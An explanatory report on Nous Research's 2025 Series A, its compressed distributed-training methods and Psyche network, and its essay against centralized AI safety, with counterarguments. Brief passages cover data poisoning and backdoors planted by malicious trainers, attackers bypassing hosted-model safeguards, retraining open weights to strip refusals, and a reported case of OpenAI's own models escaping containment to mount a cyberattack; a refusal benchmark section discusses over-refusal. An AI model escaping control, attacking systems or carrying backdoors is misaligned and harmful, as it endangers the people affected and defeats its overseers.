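# The $50 Million Series A of Nous Research in 2025: The Investors' Reasons and the Lab's Case Against Centralized AI Safety

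## How Nous Research began and how its distributed training works, 2022 to early 2025

Nous Research is an American AI lab that publishes language models under the name Hermes and builds software for training models on computers in different places, connected over the ordinary internet. In April 2025, when it had about twenty staff, it raised $50 million in a Series A, usually a company's first large round of outside investment after seed funding. Almost all of the money came from Paradigm, a venture firm that specializes in cryptocurrency (Schwartz, 2025, *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*). Nous Research describes its mission as advancing human rights and freedoms by creating and spreading open source language models. Its main technical asset, which is essential to understanding the investment, was a way to reduce the data that machines exchange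 while training a model together.

### Volunteers, Hermes and a company

Karan Malhotra, one of the founders, told Schwartz that the lab started in 2022 as a group of volunteers who met on Discord, GitHub and Twitter. On the podcast Practical AI in February 2024, Malhotra said the group made its first joint model after Meta released Llama in early 2023. So the volunteers probably got to know each other in 2022 and first built something under the Nous name later.

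Meta's Llama series let other developers skip pre-training, usually the most expensive stage of making a language model. A language model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Its weights then encode a great deal about language, but it is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training shapes its behavior, for example by fine-tuning it on sample questions with good answers. Meta released Llama with open weights, which means that anyone can download, run and modify them.

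The volunteers skipped it. Stanford researchers had just shown, with a model called Alpaca, that fine-tuning a small Llama on answers from one of OpenAI's models improved it a great deal. Malhotra wanted to try this using only answers from GPT-4, which was stronger and more expensive, and found that a developer known online as Teknium was already collecting them. Their first attempt, built on a model that others had already fine-tuned, was only okay. The second, built on plain Llama, became Hermes. Malhotra recalled 50,000 to perhaps 100,000 training examples, and liked the result partly because it was "uncensored." It picked up much of GPT-4's knowledge without the safety training that makes OpenAI's models refuse some requests.

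Strangers then asked to join Nous Research, which at that point was a name two people had given their shared project. The two opened a private Discord server, which grew to about 40 people. Teknium continued working on Hermes mostly alone. Nous Research's release list includes a Hermes model built on Llama 2 in July 2023, followed by versions built on models from the French company Mistral and on the Chinese model Yi. When Teknium published more than a million of the examples used to train the series, the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) wrote that it had "an excellent reputation". Hermes 3, released in August 2024, came in three sizes up to 405 billion parameters, all post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, according to The Decoder.

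The group also did its own research. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to increase how much text a model can handle at once, using a tenth of the training text that earlier methods needed.

The company was founded in 2023. The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026) names Jeffrey Quesnelle, Malhotra, Teknium and Shivani Mitra as the founders. VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model using machines distributed* also lists chief scientist Bowen Peng as a co-founder. Seed investors had funded the company by early 2024.

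Hermes depended on other companies' work, which made it a risky basis for an independent lab. Malhotra said on Practical AI that neither the model nor the data would have existed without Meta and OpenAI. If Meta and the other suppliers stopped publishing weights, Nous would have no new models to post-train. To stop relying on their weights, Nous would have to pre-train its own models, which normally takes a data center.

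### Why the machines normally sit together

At each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and the software calculates how much to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the error. This list of corrections, one number per parameter, is called the gradient. Training on a single chip would take far too long, so developers commonly give each of many chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. To keep the copies identical, the chips exchange and average their gradients at every step before changing any parameters.

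An invented but realistic example shows how long sending gradients can take. A model with 15 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per value, has 30 gigabytes of gradients. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, one machine needs 40 minutes to send them. Over 11,000 steps, that comes to about 300 days, not counting computation. Compressing the gradients by a factor of 1,000 would cut the sending time to 2.4 seconds per step, or a little over seven hours in total.

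A typical home connection uploads at 60 megabits a second, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) over such connections would take 5,000 years. So developers wire thousands of chips together in one building with high-speed links. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) argues that, as a result, only governments and large technology companies in rich countries can afford to train such models.

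Engineers can cut the traffic by exchanging less often or by exchanging less each time. DiLoCo, a method that came out in 2023, lets every machine work alone for up to several hundred steps and then synchronizes. Nous took the other route and kept an exchange at every step, but made it tiny. (The account in SiliconANGLE's *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm* (2025), of nodes that train independently instead of coordinating at every step, fits DiLoCo and not Nous's method.)

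### DeMo, step by step

The method began with DeMo, short for decoupled momentum. Peng and Quesnelle developed it with Diederik Kingma, a member of OpenAI's founding team. Momentum is a running average of past gradients, which most training software keeps so that one odd batch of text does not throw the model off course. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, let each machine keep a momentum of its own and share only the most important part of it. One training step goes like this:

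1. Each machine computes a gradient on its own text and adds it to its own momentum: M ← βM + G. Here M is the momentum, G the gradient, and β a number just below 1 (0.999 in most of the experiments) that sets how slowly old gradients fade. The machines average nothing yet, so their momentums drift apart.
2. The machine cuts its momentum into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and applies a discrete cosine transform to each block. The transform rewrites the 4,096 numbers as the strengths of 4,096 wave patterns, from slow to fast. JPEG compression does the same to the pixels of a photograph.
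3. From each block the machine picks the k largest strengths. In the main experiments k ran from 1 to 32.
4. It subtracts what it is about to send, in whole or in part, from its own momentum. The rest stays behind and builds up until some later step selects it.
5. The machines exchange the chosen strengths, together with their positions in the block, and average them.
6. The inverse transform turns these few averaged strengths back into a full block of approximate momentum, the same on every machine.
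7. Each machine updates its weights: w ← w − η · sign(M). Every weight moves by the same small amount η, up or down depending on the sign of its entry in the rebuilt momentum. (A further small term pulls the weights toward zero.)

Training got clearly worse when Peng and colleagues removed step 4, because the machines kept selecting and sending the same components. The transform lets each exchange change every weight in a block, since a wave pattern spreads over the whole block. Without it, each exchange would change only a few weights per block.

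Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, a post from May 2025, explains the method by analogy with JPEG, which can discard high-frequency waves because photographs mostly change gradually. The analogy is only partly right, because a random transform worked about as well as the cosine one in the DeMo experiments. This suggests that the method works mainly because the transform spreads the update out, and that the momentum need not be smooth like a photograph. The cosine transform was chosen because it takes little computation.

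In a single post, Nous later described two changes to DisTrO, its name for the wider family of methods that grew out of DeMo. First, a machine starts computing the next step while the results of the last one are still arriving. This keeps the chips from sitting idle during the exchange, but each new update comes from a model that still lacks the previous one. Second, machines send only the sign of each chosen strength, plus or minus, along with its position. Nous found that the magnitudes added practically nothing, and dropping them shrank the messages by a further factor of more than three.

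### How large the saving is

In *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, Nous Research claimed that the compression was 1,000 to 10,000 times at every training step, but its research papers support only part of that figure.

Peng and colleagues trained two models on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) each, and compared DeMo with AdamW, the standard method. They claimed a saving of 85 times for a model with 300 million parameters and 44 times for one with a billion, in both cases with no loss of accuracy. Their results for the larger model in fact allow more than that:

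| Method | Sent per machine per step | Saving | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,417 MB | none | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| DeMo, k = 16 | 55 MB | 44 times | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| DeMo, k = 2 | 6.9 MB | about 350 times | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| DeMo, k = 1 | 3.4 MB | about 700 times | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The last three columns show accuracy on standard tests of common sense and school science. DeMo matched AdamW at a 350-fold saving but fell behind on one of the three tests at 700-fold. If sending only signs triples the saving, as Nous found, the total is between 1,000-fold and 2,000-fold, which makes the bottom of the advertised range believable. However, when the team tuned AdamW carefully in a shorter comparison on the small model, AdamW learned more than DeMo from the same number of steps.

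In the DisTrO report of August 2024, Peng and colleagues measured an 857-fold reduction in the data exchanged between GPUs when training a model with 1.2 billion parameters, from 74.4 gigabytes per step to 86.8 megabytes. Based on preliminary tests, they mentioned reductions of 1,000 to 3,000 times for pre-training. They mentioned 10,000 times only for post-training and fine-tuning, but the Psyche announcement used that figure without the restriction.

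Even the 857-fold reduction comes from a generous comparison, in which a machine receives 74.4 gigabytes because each of the 31 others sends it a complete gradient of 2.4 gigabytes. Standard software adds gradients together along the way, so it moves only about twice the size of one gradient per machine. Compared with that, 86.8 megabytes is a reduction of a little over 50 times. The reduction is much larger for uploads, because each machine has to send only 2.8 megabytes if a server combines the results.

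DeMo is limited mainly by how much each machine must download. Each one needs the selections of all the others, so the volume grows with the number of participants. With 700 machines and no server to combine their results, each machine would download as much as one full gradient, even at the most extreme setting in the table. Peng and colleagues acknowledged this limit and wrote that they designed DeMo mainly for a small number of data centers in different places, each acting as one large worker, which is far fewer participants than a network of thousands of people lending their graphics cards would have.

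### The December 2024 test and the Psyche network

Nous held the first public test of its distributed training in December 2024, when it pre-trained a model with 15 billion parameters on machines at several sites in the United States and Europe and showed the progress live on a website. VentureBeat reported during the run that Oracle, Lambda Labs, Northern Data, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster supplied the computers, which used Nvidia's H100, then a top data-center chip. The run went past 11,000 steps. According to Nous, machines that joined partway through sped up the training, and failures of individual machines did not affect it.

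The test was good evidence that the method works between professional data centers, with a model more than ten times the size of those in the papers. It did not involve home computers, and VentureBeat noted that weaker hardware had yet to be explored.

In January 2025 Nous announced Psyche, a network meant to open such runs to outsiders. Psyche coordinates the runs through Solana, a blockchain, which is a public record that many independent computers maintain so that no single owner controls it. Nous argued that this would make training hard to censor and robust against failures. The trial version would admit only computers that Nous had approved, and open access would come later.

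Nous Research described the design in a May 2025 post. A coordinator program on the blockchain keeps the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next, and supplies the random numbers that determine who trains on which text. Clients, which are machines with graphics chips, do the training. They send their compressed results directly to one another because a blockchain would be far too slow for that. They join or leave between "epochs" of, say, 500 steps, so an owner can withdraw a machine when a better-paying job turns up.

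Some clients also serve as witnesses at each step. A witness records whose results have arrived and sends the coordinator a compact proof. If too few witnesses report, the coordinator pauses the run. Verifying that a client did the work honestly is much harder than confirming that its results arrived, and Nous had a theoretical model for this verification but no practical implementation.

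## The April 2025 round: terms, investors and reasons

Schwartz broke the news of the Series A on April 25, 2025, while Nous was still building Psyche. Paradigm confirmed the $50 million. The widely repeated "token valuation" of $1 billion came from one person who knew the terms and spoke anonymously because they were confidential. Nous planned to spend much of the money on computing power and the rest on research. Architect Partners' *Weekly Crypto Financing Snapshot* (2025) also lists hiring as a planned use.

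Earlier investors had put in about $20 million, in seed rounds that Schwartz does not itemize. One round closed in January 2024. According to CypherHunter's *Nous Research raised $5.2 million in a Seed funding round*, the venture firms Distributed Global and OSS Capital led it, and the individual investors included Vipul Ved Prakash of the AI company Together AI and the crypto investor Balaji Srinivasan (not to be confused with Paradigm's Arjun Balaji, who appears below).

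Some outlets gave the size of the 2025 round as $65 million. Parsers VC's *Nous Research* (2025) describes a single round of that size led by Paradigm. According to Architect Partners, the figure combines Paradigm's $50 million with $15 million from an earlier round that Nous had not announced. The investors in the earlier round were Together AI, Distributed Global, North Island Ventures, Delphi Digital and Raj Gokal, a co-founder of Solana. This breakdown is consistent with the total of roughly $20 million in seed money, which is the sum of $15 million and $5.2 million. Nous had therefore raised about $70 million by the end of April 2025.

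### What the $1 billion measures

A share valuation is the price of a whole company, calculated from what investors paid for part of it. A token valuation applies the same calculation to a project's crypto tokens, which are tradable units recorded on a blockchain. Nous had no token, and Malhotra told Schwartz that the team was still deciding whether to reward contributors with its own token or with Solana's existing currency. The $1 billion valuation was therefore for tokens that Nous might never create.

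Investors put prices on unissued tokens because crypto deals often include rights to them. The Block's *Why equity plus token warrants is the new go-to formula* (2022) describes an arrangement in which the investor buys shares and also gets a warrant, a right to claim some of the tokens if the company ever issues any. Startups prefer this to selling tokens outright because US regulators are more likely to treat a token as a security if the company sold it to raise money. Investors like it because shares can bring rights, such as board seats, that tokens usually do not. Schwartz does not report whether Paradigm's deal took this form.

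*Fundraising & Deal Structure* (Walden, 2020), a talk for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, shows how far apart a company's equity and token valuations can be. An investor pays $1 million for 20% of a company, which values its equity at $5 million. The company later creates a token and reserves half of the supply for its users. The investor gets 20% of the other half, or 10% of all tokens, so the $1 million investment values the whole supply at $10 million. If the company instead reserves three quarters for users, the investor gets 5% and the token valuation rises to $20 million, although the company and the amount invested are the same.

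In Walden's setup, the share valuation equals the token valuation times the fraction of tokens that goes to the team and investors. For Nous, a $1 billion token valuation would mean a share valuation of $500 million if users got half the tokens, and $250 million if they got three quarters. Outsiders can't calculate Nous's share valuation reliably, because they don't know the split and warrant terms vary. *5 Things to Know About Token Warrants*, a guide from the law firm Orrick, notes that some warrants calculate the investor's portion from all tokens, including those for users, which would make the two valuations equal. Others give investors 1.25 or 1.5 times their normal portion.

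Later coverage often dropped the distinction. The Defiant's *Paradigm Leads $50 Million Series A in Solana-Based Decentralized AI Startup* has "Valued at $1 Billion" in its headline and mentions tokens only in the text. In China, 茄子 (2026), in *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿*, called the $1 billion a post-money valuation (the company's value including the new investment) and counted Nous as a unicorn from then on. The Block kept the word "token" but described the $1.5 billion valuation of the 2026 round as a sharp step up from the 2025 deal. Dina (2026), in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*, attributes the $1.5 billion figure to The Wall Street Journal. That figure is a valuation of the company, so the value of the shares tripled if they were worth $500 million in 2025, or rose by half if they were worth $1 billion.

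Companies can report the valuation of their shares separately from the tokens and warrants they give investors. When the chatbot company Venice AI raised $65 million in July 2026, its founder gave a share valuation of $1 billion and listed the tokens and warrants that investors also received, according to The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026).

### Paradigm's reasons

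Paradigm publicly explained the investment in one sentence. Arjun Balaji, a partner at the firm, told Schwartz that Nous's open, community-oriented approach was "a powerful contrast to the closed, centralized efforts from incumbent labs." His statement includes no revenue forecast or mention of a token, so any account of how Paradigm expected to make money is inference.

According to Schwartz, Fred Ehrsam, a co-founder of the crypto exchange Coinbase, and Matt Huang, formerly of the venture firm Sequoia, founded Paradigm in 2018. The firm invested in FTX, another crypto exchange, which collapsed in late 2022. After the collapse, Schwartz writes, Paradigm indicated that it would pivot toward AI.

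The firm's own statements at the time were more guarded. In May 2023 Paradigm removed all mention of crypto from its home page and began to call itself a "research-driven technology" investor. By then it had reportedly written down its $290 million stake in FTX to zero. Sraders and Schwartz (2023), in *Crypto VC firm Paradigm plays down A.I. ambitions*, reported that one of the firm's investors and some founders it had backed were annoyed that nobody had told them about the change. Alana Palmedo, the chief operating officer, denied any pivot away from crypto. Huang said some of the research team had been "tinkering" with AI. In a thread that June, reprinted as Huang (2023), *Matt Huang, Co-Founder of Paradigm, Confirms That Paradigm Is Dedicated to Crypto*, he called developments in AI "too interesting to ignore" and rejected the idea that crypto and AI compete. Days later the firm put crypto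 back on its website, and Huang called the removal "kind of ridiculous", according to The Block's *Crypto is 'so back' on Paradigm's website* (2023).

None of these statements links the interest in AI to the loss on FTX. The timing makes a link plausible, but ChatGPT came out the same month Huang publicly regretted the FTX investment, and investors of every kind were turning to AI.

A year later the firm raised $850 million for a third fund. Paradigm (2024) said the fund was for crypto projects at the earliest stages and did not mention AI. Schwartz mentions the fund to show how large Paradigm is, but does not say that the Nous money came from it.

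Paradigm's earlier AI investment is a better guide to its thinking. Vana runs a blockchain network on which people pool their personal data for training AI and earn a stake in the resulting models. Vana (2024) announced an $18 million Series A with Paradigm, whose Jackson Dahl praised its work toward "user-owned data." Vana asks the public for data, while Nous asks for computing power, and both planned to use a blockchain to record who contributed. Sraders and Schwartz report that Huang had suggested in 2023 that crypto funds might do best in AI by backing projects that combine the two fields. Nous fits that description, so the investment seems more like an extension of Paradigm's usual crypto business than a pivot.

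### Other backers and rival investments

Delphi Digital had invested in the earlier $15 million round, so the fuller argument it published on its research site is partly advocacy. In that article, *Psyche on Solana*, Twill argues that AI is becoming "the infrastructure of power" and that a few corporations control it because they own the data centers. Without intervention, Twill says, those companies will steer AI toward what is profitable for them. Twill sees Psyche as important because it removes the need for a data center. One reader asked below the article how to qualify for an airdrop, a free handout of tokens to early users, although Nous had not promised a token.

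Investors in similar companies gave similar reasons. Pluralis Research, which wants to split a model into parts so that no participant has to hold all of it, raised $7.6 million in March 2025. The venture firm Union Square Ventures (USV) co-led that round and wrote that it wanted a more open AI ecosystem. Weiss (2025), in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*, reports that the investors got shares and a warrant for a possible future token. Pluralis had no product, and its founder said he had raised the money on the strength of the team.

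| Company | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gensyn | 2023 | $43 million |
| Prime Intellect | April 2024 | $5.5 million |
| Pluralis | March 2025 | $7.6 million |
| Nous Research | April 2025 | $50 million |
| Prime Intellect | 2026 | $130 million |

Paradigm's investment was more than six times the size of the Pluralis round, but Nous had also released popular models and carried out a public test run. Prime Intellect began with a plan similar to Nous's. *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform* (Rowe, 2024) describes a platform that pools surplus computing power from around the world. By the time of its $130 million round, Prime Intellect was selling tools and computing power that let companies train models on their own products, and it reported more than $100 million in annualized revenue. Its announcement of the round barely mentions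 decentralization. The size of that round is therefore weak evidence that investors had come to believe in training over the open internet.

### Malhotra's case for a blockchain

Nous's founders knew that many AI researchers distrust crypto. Malhotra told Schwartz that crypto leaves "a lot of room for grift" and that the team had hesitated to add a blockchain until its research made distributed training practical. He argued that paying in crypto would bring in idle computers, because owners would treat their contribution "less as a donation but more as a transaction." He also argued that the blockchain would discourage saboteurs from sending back harmful results that could spoil the model.

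The first argument is partly right, since few people will run an expensive graphics card for months without pay. But a company can also pay suppliers in dollars. A blockchain helps mainly when there are many small suppliers in many countries, or when no single company should be able to decide who gets paid. Neither condition held at the start, since Nous planned to admit only participants with access to data centers.

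A network that pays for results also makes it profitable to fake them. *Verde* (2025), a paper on checking outsourced AI work, distinguishes a lazy trainer, who skips some of the work and returns an approximate result, from a malicious one, who poisons the training data or plants a backdoor (hidden behavior that a particular input sets off). Volunteers have little reason to be lazy in this sense, because they can leave instead.

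For the second argument, Schwartz points to Byzantine fault tolerance, the ability of a system to keep working when some of its members fail or send false information. In a typical design, the computers that maintain a blockchain can agree on one record as long as fewer than a third of them send false information. This works because each computer can check a new entry itself, for example by confirming that a payment carries the right signature and that the payer has enough money.

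Checking a gradient means repeating the training, which Solana's computers do not do. Psyche's blockchain record shows only who took part and whether results arrived, so a poisoned result that arrives on time looks the same as a legitimate one. SiliconANGLE reports a more modest hope, that the blockchain's audit trail will help Nous detect poisoning. A permanent record could help trace a bad result to its sender, but only after someone has found that the result is bad.

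### Checking the work

Nous planned to check results by having some machines repeat the work of others and comparing the two. Repeating everything would at least double the computation, so a large network would presumably use spot checks. Suppose checkers redo a random 5% of results and always recognize a fake. A machine that fakes every step to avoid work has a 36% chance of going undetected for 20 steps and less than a 1% chance for 100. A saboteur who needs only three bad steps goes undetected 86% of the time. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching machines that avoid work than at catching sabotage.

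They also depend on recognizing a fake, which is hard because two honest machines can get different answers. Computers round during a calculation, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips split long sums in different ways, and training repeats such sums billions of times. Nous Research gives a second reason, specific to its method: the machines never fully average their uncompressed results, so their copies of the model differ slightly, and this affects which components each one selects to send.

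Nous therefore looked for results that were similar enough, using three measures:

- The Jaccard index divides the number of items two results share by the number that appear in either. It misses changes in order.
- Manhattan distance adds up the sizes of all the differences. An attacker can hide a change in one place by matching more closely elsewhere.
- Hamming distance counts the positions at which two results differ, but not by how much.

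An attacker would have to fool all three at once. The limits are hard to set because strict ones reject honest machines, while loose ones let an attacker push the model slightly in the same direction at every step. Nous wrote that only experiments could show how much damage such small pushes might do, and called practical verification "still an open problem." Its engineering partner, LambdaClass, also described the measures as under exploration in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*.

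Other methods also have drawbacks. *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (Boniardi, Bishop and Haire, 2025) notes that secure chips, which can certify the program they ran, require special hardware, and that computing on encrypted data requires far too much processing power. In the meantime, Nous Research relied on screening the computers for Psyche's trial version, which it called a "centralized (trusted) environment." That is a reasonable way to keep saboteurs out, but the protection depends on Nous's judgment of its suppliers, not on the blockchain.

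Gensyn has made the clearest progress since then. Its *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a system in which several providers do the same job. If their answers differ, a referee repeatedly halves the range of operations to find the first one on which they disagree, then reruns it to see who was wrong. The search takes only about 40 rounds, even among a trillion operations. The method gives the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest. Honest machines must produce exactly the same results, so Gensyn also wrote software that forces different chips to do their arithmetic in the same order.

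This removes the rounding problem, but Psyche could not simply adopt it. Under Nous's method, the data a machine sends depends on its own momentum, accumulated over many earlier steps, so a checker would also need an exact copy of that momentum. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*, an update that followed the network's first training run, announces more runs and support for more kinds of models, but no working method for verifying that participants computed their results honestly.

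## The lab's case against centralized AI safety, and the replies

Nous wanted a training network without an owner because it doesn't trust a few companies and governments to decide who may build powerful models. It argued this in an essay written in the second half of 2024, before the US presidential election, and published under two titles, *From Black Box to Glass House* and *Open Source AI Ethics*. Nous was answering people who want to outlaw open models or require developers to get a license, though it names none of them.

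The essay is friendlier to closed companies than its title suggests. Nous writes that they "have their place in the drive for human progress" and a right to exist, and asks for the same consideration for open developers. Someone could agree with all of that and still think some models are too dangerous to publish. The disagreement is over those models and who decides which ones they are.

### Leaks and released weights

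Nous argues that secrecy fails anyway, because employees take knowledge to new jobs and hackers break in. Even US federal agencies reported 32,000 breaches in 2023. Its examples from AI are a hack of OpenAI's internal messaging, a data leak at Anthropic and the leak of Mistral's Miqu 70B model. Only the last involved a model, which weakens the examples as evidence.

Even if every lab eventually leaks its weights, keeping them secret delays access, whereas publishing them gives everyone access immediately. If a lab has a 20% chance of leaking its weights each year, there is a 64% chance that they are still secret after two years, which gives hospitals, banks and software makers time to prepare. However, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, open-weight models lag less than a year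 behind the leading closed ones. Unless open developers also hold something back, secrecy at OpenAI or Anthropic may delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only months.

The main objection to releasing weights is that nobody can recall them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests, change safeguards quickly and close abusive accounts. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it sent cybersecurity requests to one weaker model and biology requests that had been flagged to another, according to Last Week in AI's *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some Dots* (2026). People who download a model can run it without such filters and retrain it to weaken its built-in refusals. The 2026 edition of the safety report, summarized in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, also found that misuse is harder to prevent and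 trace with open weights.

Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. In tests described in the 2025 update, sophisticated attackers got past them about half the time when given ten attempts. This result gives some support to Nous's view that safety through secrecy is "security theatre". But a company that hosts a model has a chance to notice the attempts and fix the weakness, whereas usually only the attacker knows about attempts on downloaded weights.

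Nous also cites Linux, writing that its developers find and fix vulnerabilities over 50% faster than closed-source companies do. But the incentives differ when someone misuses a model. A company that runs Linux installs the patch because it would be the victim of an attack, while someone who misuses a model wants the flaw to stay and will keep the old version.

Nous has a stronger argument about research. It argues that without weights, outsiders can study a model's safety only at the discretion of two or three corporations. Outsiders can learn a good deal just by asking a model questions. Ozerov (2026) did this for the testing company Vals AI in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, which compared the political answers of open and closed models. But outsiders need the weights to examine the computations inside a model, or to retrain it and see what changes. A developer could share the weights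 only with vetted researchers, an option the essay does not discuss. The developer would then be choosing its own inspectors, which is close to what Nous objects to.

### Dangerous information and dangerous skills

Nous also argues that keeping dangerous information out of models achieves little, because books and search engines already contain it. It compares language models to celebrity cookbooks, which have not turned their readers into Michelin-star chefs.

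A cookbook, however, can't look at a failed sauce and explain what went wrong. The risk depends on how much more a person can do with a model than with a search engine alone, and in 2024 it was reasonable to think the difference was small. A year later Bengio and colleagues (2025) reported, in the same update, that three leading developers had put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help people build biological weapons. This doesn't show that the models do help, and an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill. The companies also ran these tests themselves, and Nous suspects that companies exaggerate catastrophic risks to keep competitors out. Still, the confidence expressed in the essay is hard to defend when the people running the tests no longer share it.

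Specialized biology software poses a similar problem. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British think tank's summary of the 2026 report, says that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those are fully open source, so about one top tool in seven is both. Of 375 tools surveyed, only 3% had any safeguards. The danger is therefore greater than Nous acknowledged, but licensing the makers of large language models would do nothing about these tools.

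The cookbook comparison no longer works for hacking, because a model can do the hacking itself. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried out the attack. Nous's supporters can fairly say that a closed lab failed to contain its own models, but the incident also suggests that people could deliberately launch such attacks with downloaded models of that strength.

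Finally, Nous argues that people learn to cope with a technology by having access to it. It says doctored pictures would fool many more people today if only Adobe and a few determined users had had the full version of Photoshop in 2012. This is plausible for deception, because suspicious viewers are harder to fool. The argument applies poorly to attacks on a hospital's computers, which public awareness does not repair. People can also get used to AI through closed chatbots, without access to model weights. According to IISD, the 2026 safety report does recommend preparing society by strengthening critical infrastructure, developing tools that detect AI-generated content and building up institutions. These measures take time, which is also a reason to delay the riskiest releases.

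### Licensing and the events of 2026

The essay's claims about political power have held up better than its claims about what models can do. Nous asked left-leaning readers how they would feel about Donald Trump controlling powerful AI, and right-leaning readers how they would feel about Kamala Harris deciding what counts as misinformation. Political opponents of the people who design a licensing office will eventually control it. Nous also expected regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to shut out competitors, and warned that foreign developers would ignore American restrictions.

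In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of national security concerns about their cyber abilities. OpenAI then limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, and opened it to the public on July 9. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes both cases. An executive order that June had explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that the country had one in practice.

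This is the best current evidence for Nous's worry, because officials decided who could use the strongest models without having a licensing law. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework. The evidence supports the capture theory less well, because the restrictions hit Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies Nous expected to benefit. The restrictions were also brief, with Anthropic's models available again on July 1, less than three weeks after the order.

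The government could step in only because the models ran on the companies' own computers. Supporters of oversight therefore want dangerous models kept closed. Nous sees the same fact as the reason to publish weights and to distribute training, which would make large runs harder for a government to find. Evidence about leaks or biology can't change either side's mind, because they disagree about whether the state or an unknown person who downloads a model is the greater threat.

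People well outside the crypto world of Nous's backers share its distrust of centralized AI. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, who fears that a few technology companies will keep the best AI to themselves. Liu wants the most advanced systems to be open and cheap, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide them. As Nous predicted, Chinese labs already publish strong models that no American license can stop. This makes American licensing less effective, but it does not make releasing a dangerous model any safer.

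### Neutral alignment and Hermes 4

Nous Research objects to central control over how models behave as well as who builds them. When it released Hermes 3 in 2024, the lab complained that closed models "hallucinate an authority's form of morality." Its alternative is neutral alignment, which means training a model to follow the user's values and instructions instead of the developer's.

Co-founder Jeffrey Quesnelle explained the idea on the podcast Intelligent Machines while he was chief executive. (Dina lists Dillon Rolnick as chief executive by October 2026.) According to TWiT's *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, an AI-generated, human-reviewed summary of the interview, Quesnelle said that the end user, not the company, should decide a model's values and personality. Users would do this mainly through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts.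 Quesnelle also suggested that the biggest threat is a tiny elite controlling what billions of people see and hear, not a rogue superintelligence. If he is right, much of Nous's position follows, but someone more afraid of what a lone user might do would want developers to keep some limits that no user can switch off.

In practice, the system prompt often comes from the company that built the app, so a customer talking to a bank's assistant gets the bank's choices, whichever model the bank uses. A user who gives no instructions still gets answers shaped by whatever leanings the model acquired in training. Neutral alignment can make those defaults easier to change, but it can't eliminate them.

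Nous tested the idea most fully with Hermes 4, which it released in August 2025. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls the models "neutrally-aligned" and compares their conversation with that of competitors. Given an obviously fictional scene, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 frequently broke character to identify themselves as AI systems, while Hermes 4 tended to stay in character. When a system prompt told the models not to flatter the user, most only became less polite, but Hermes 4 also changed its written reasoning to include the explicit aim of steering the conversation away from deference. The report describes these sample conversations without giving counts, so they illustrate the model's flexibility but do not measure it. Swindlers who need a convincing character would presumably find that flexibility as useful as novelists do.

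### What RefusalBench measures

Nous built its own test to measure how often models refuse requests. Teknium and colleagues picked 32 categories of requests that leading models typically refuse and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judged whether each answer was a refusal, and the scores are averages of five runs. A higher score generally means fewer refusals, but in three categories (harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm) refusals raise the score.

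| Model, August 2025 | Weights | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | open | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | closed | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | open | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | open | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 17.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | closed | 17 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 11.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 5.60 |

Nous's post-training clearly made a difference, since the largest Hermes 4 was built on Llama 3.1 405B and scored two to almost three times as high. The ranking also shows that open weights and willingness to answer are separate. Grok 4 is closed and came second, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b refused more than any closed model in the table.

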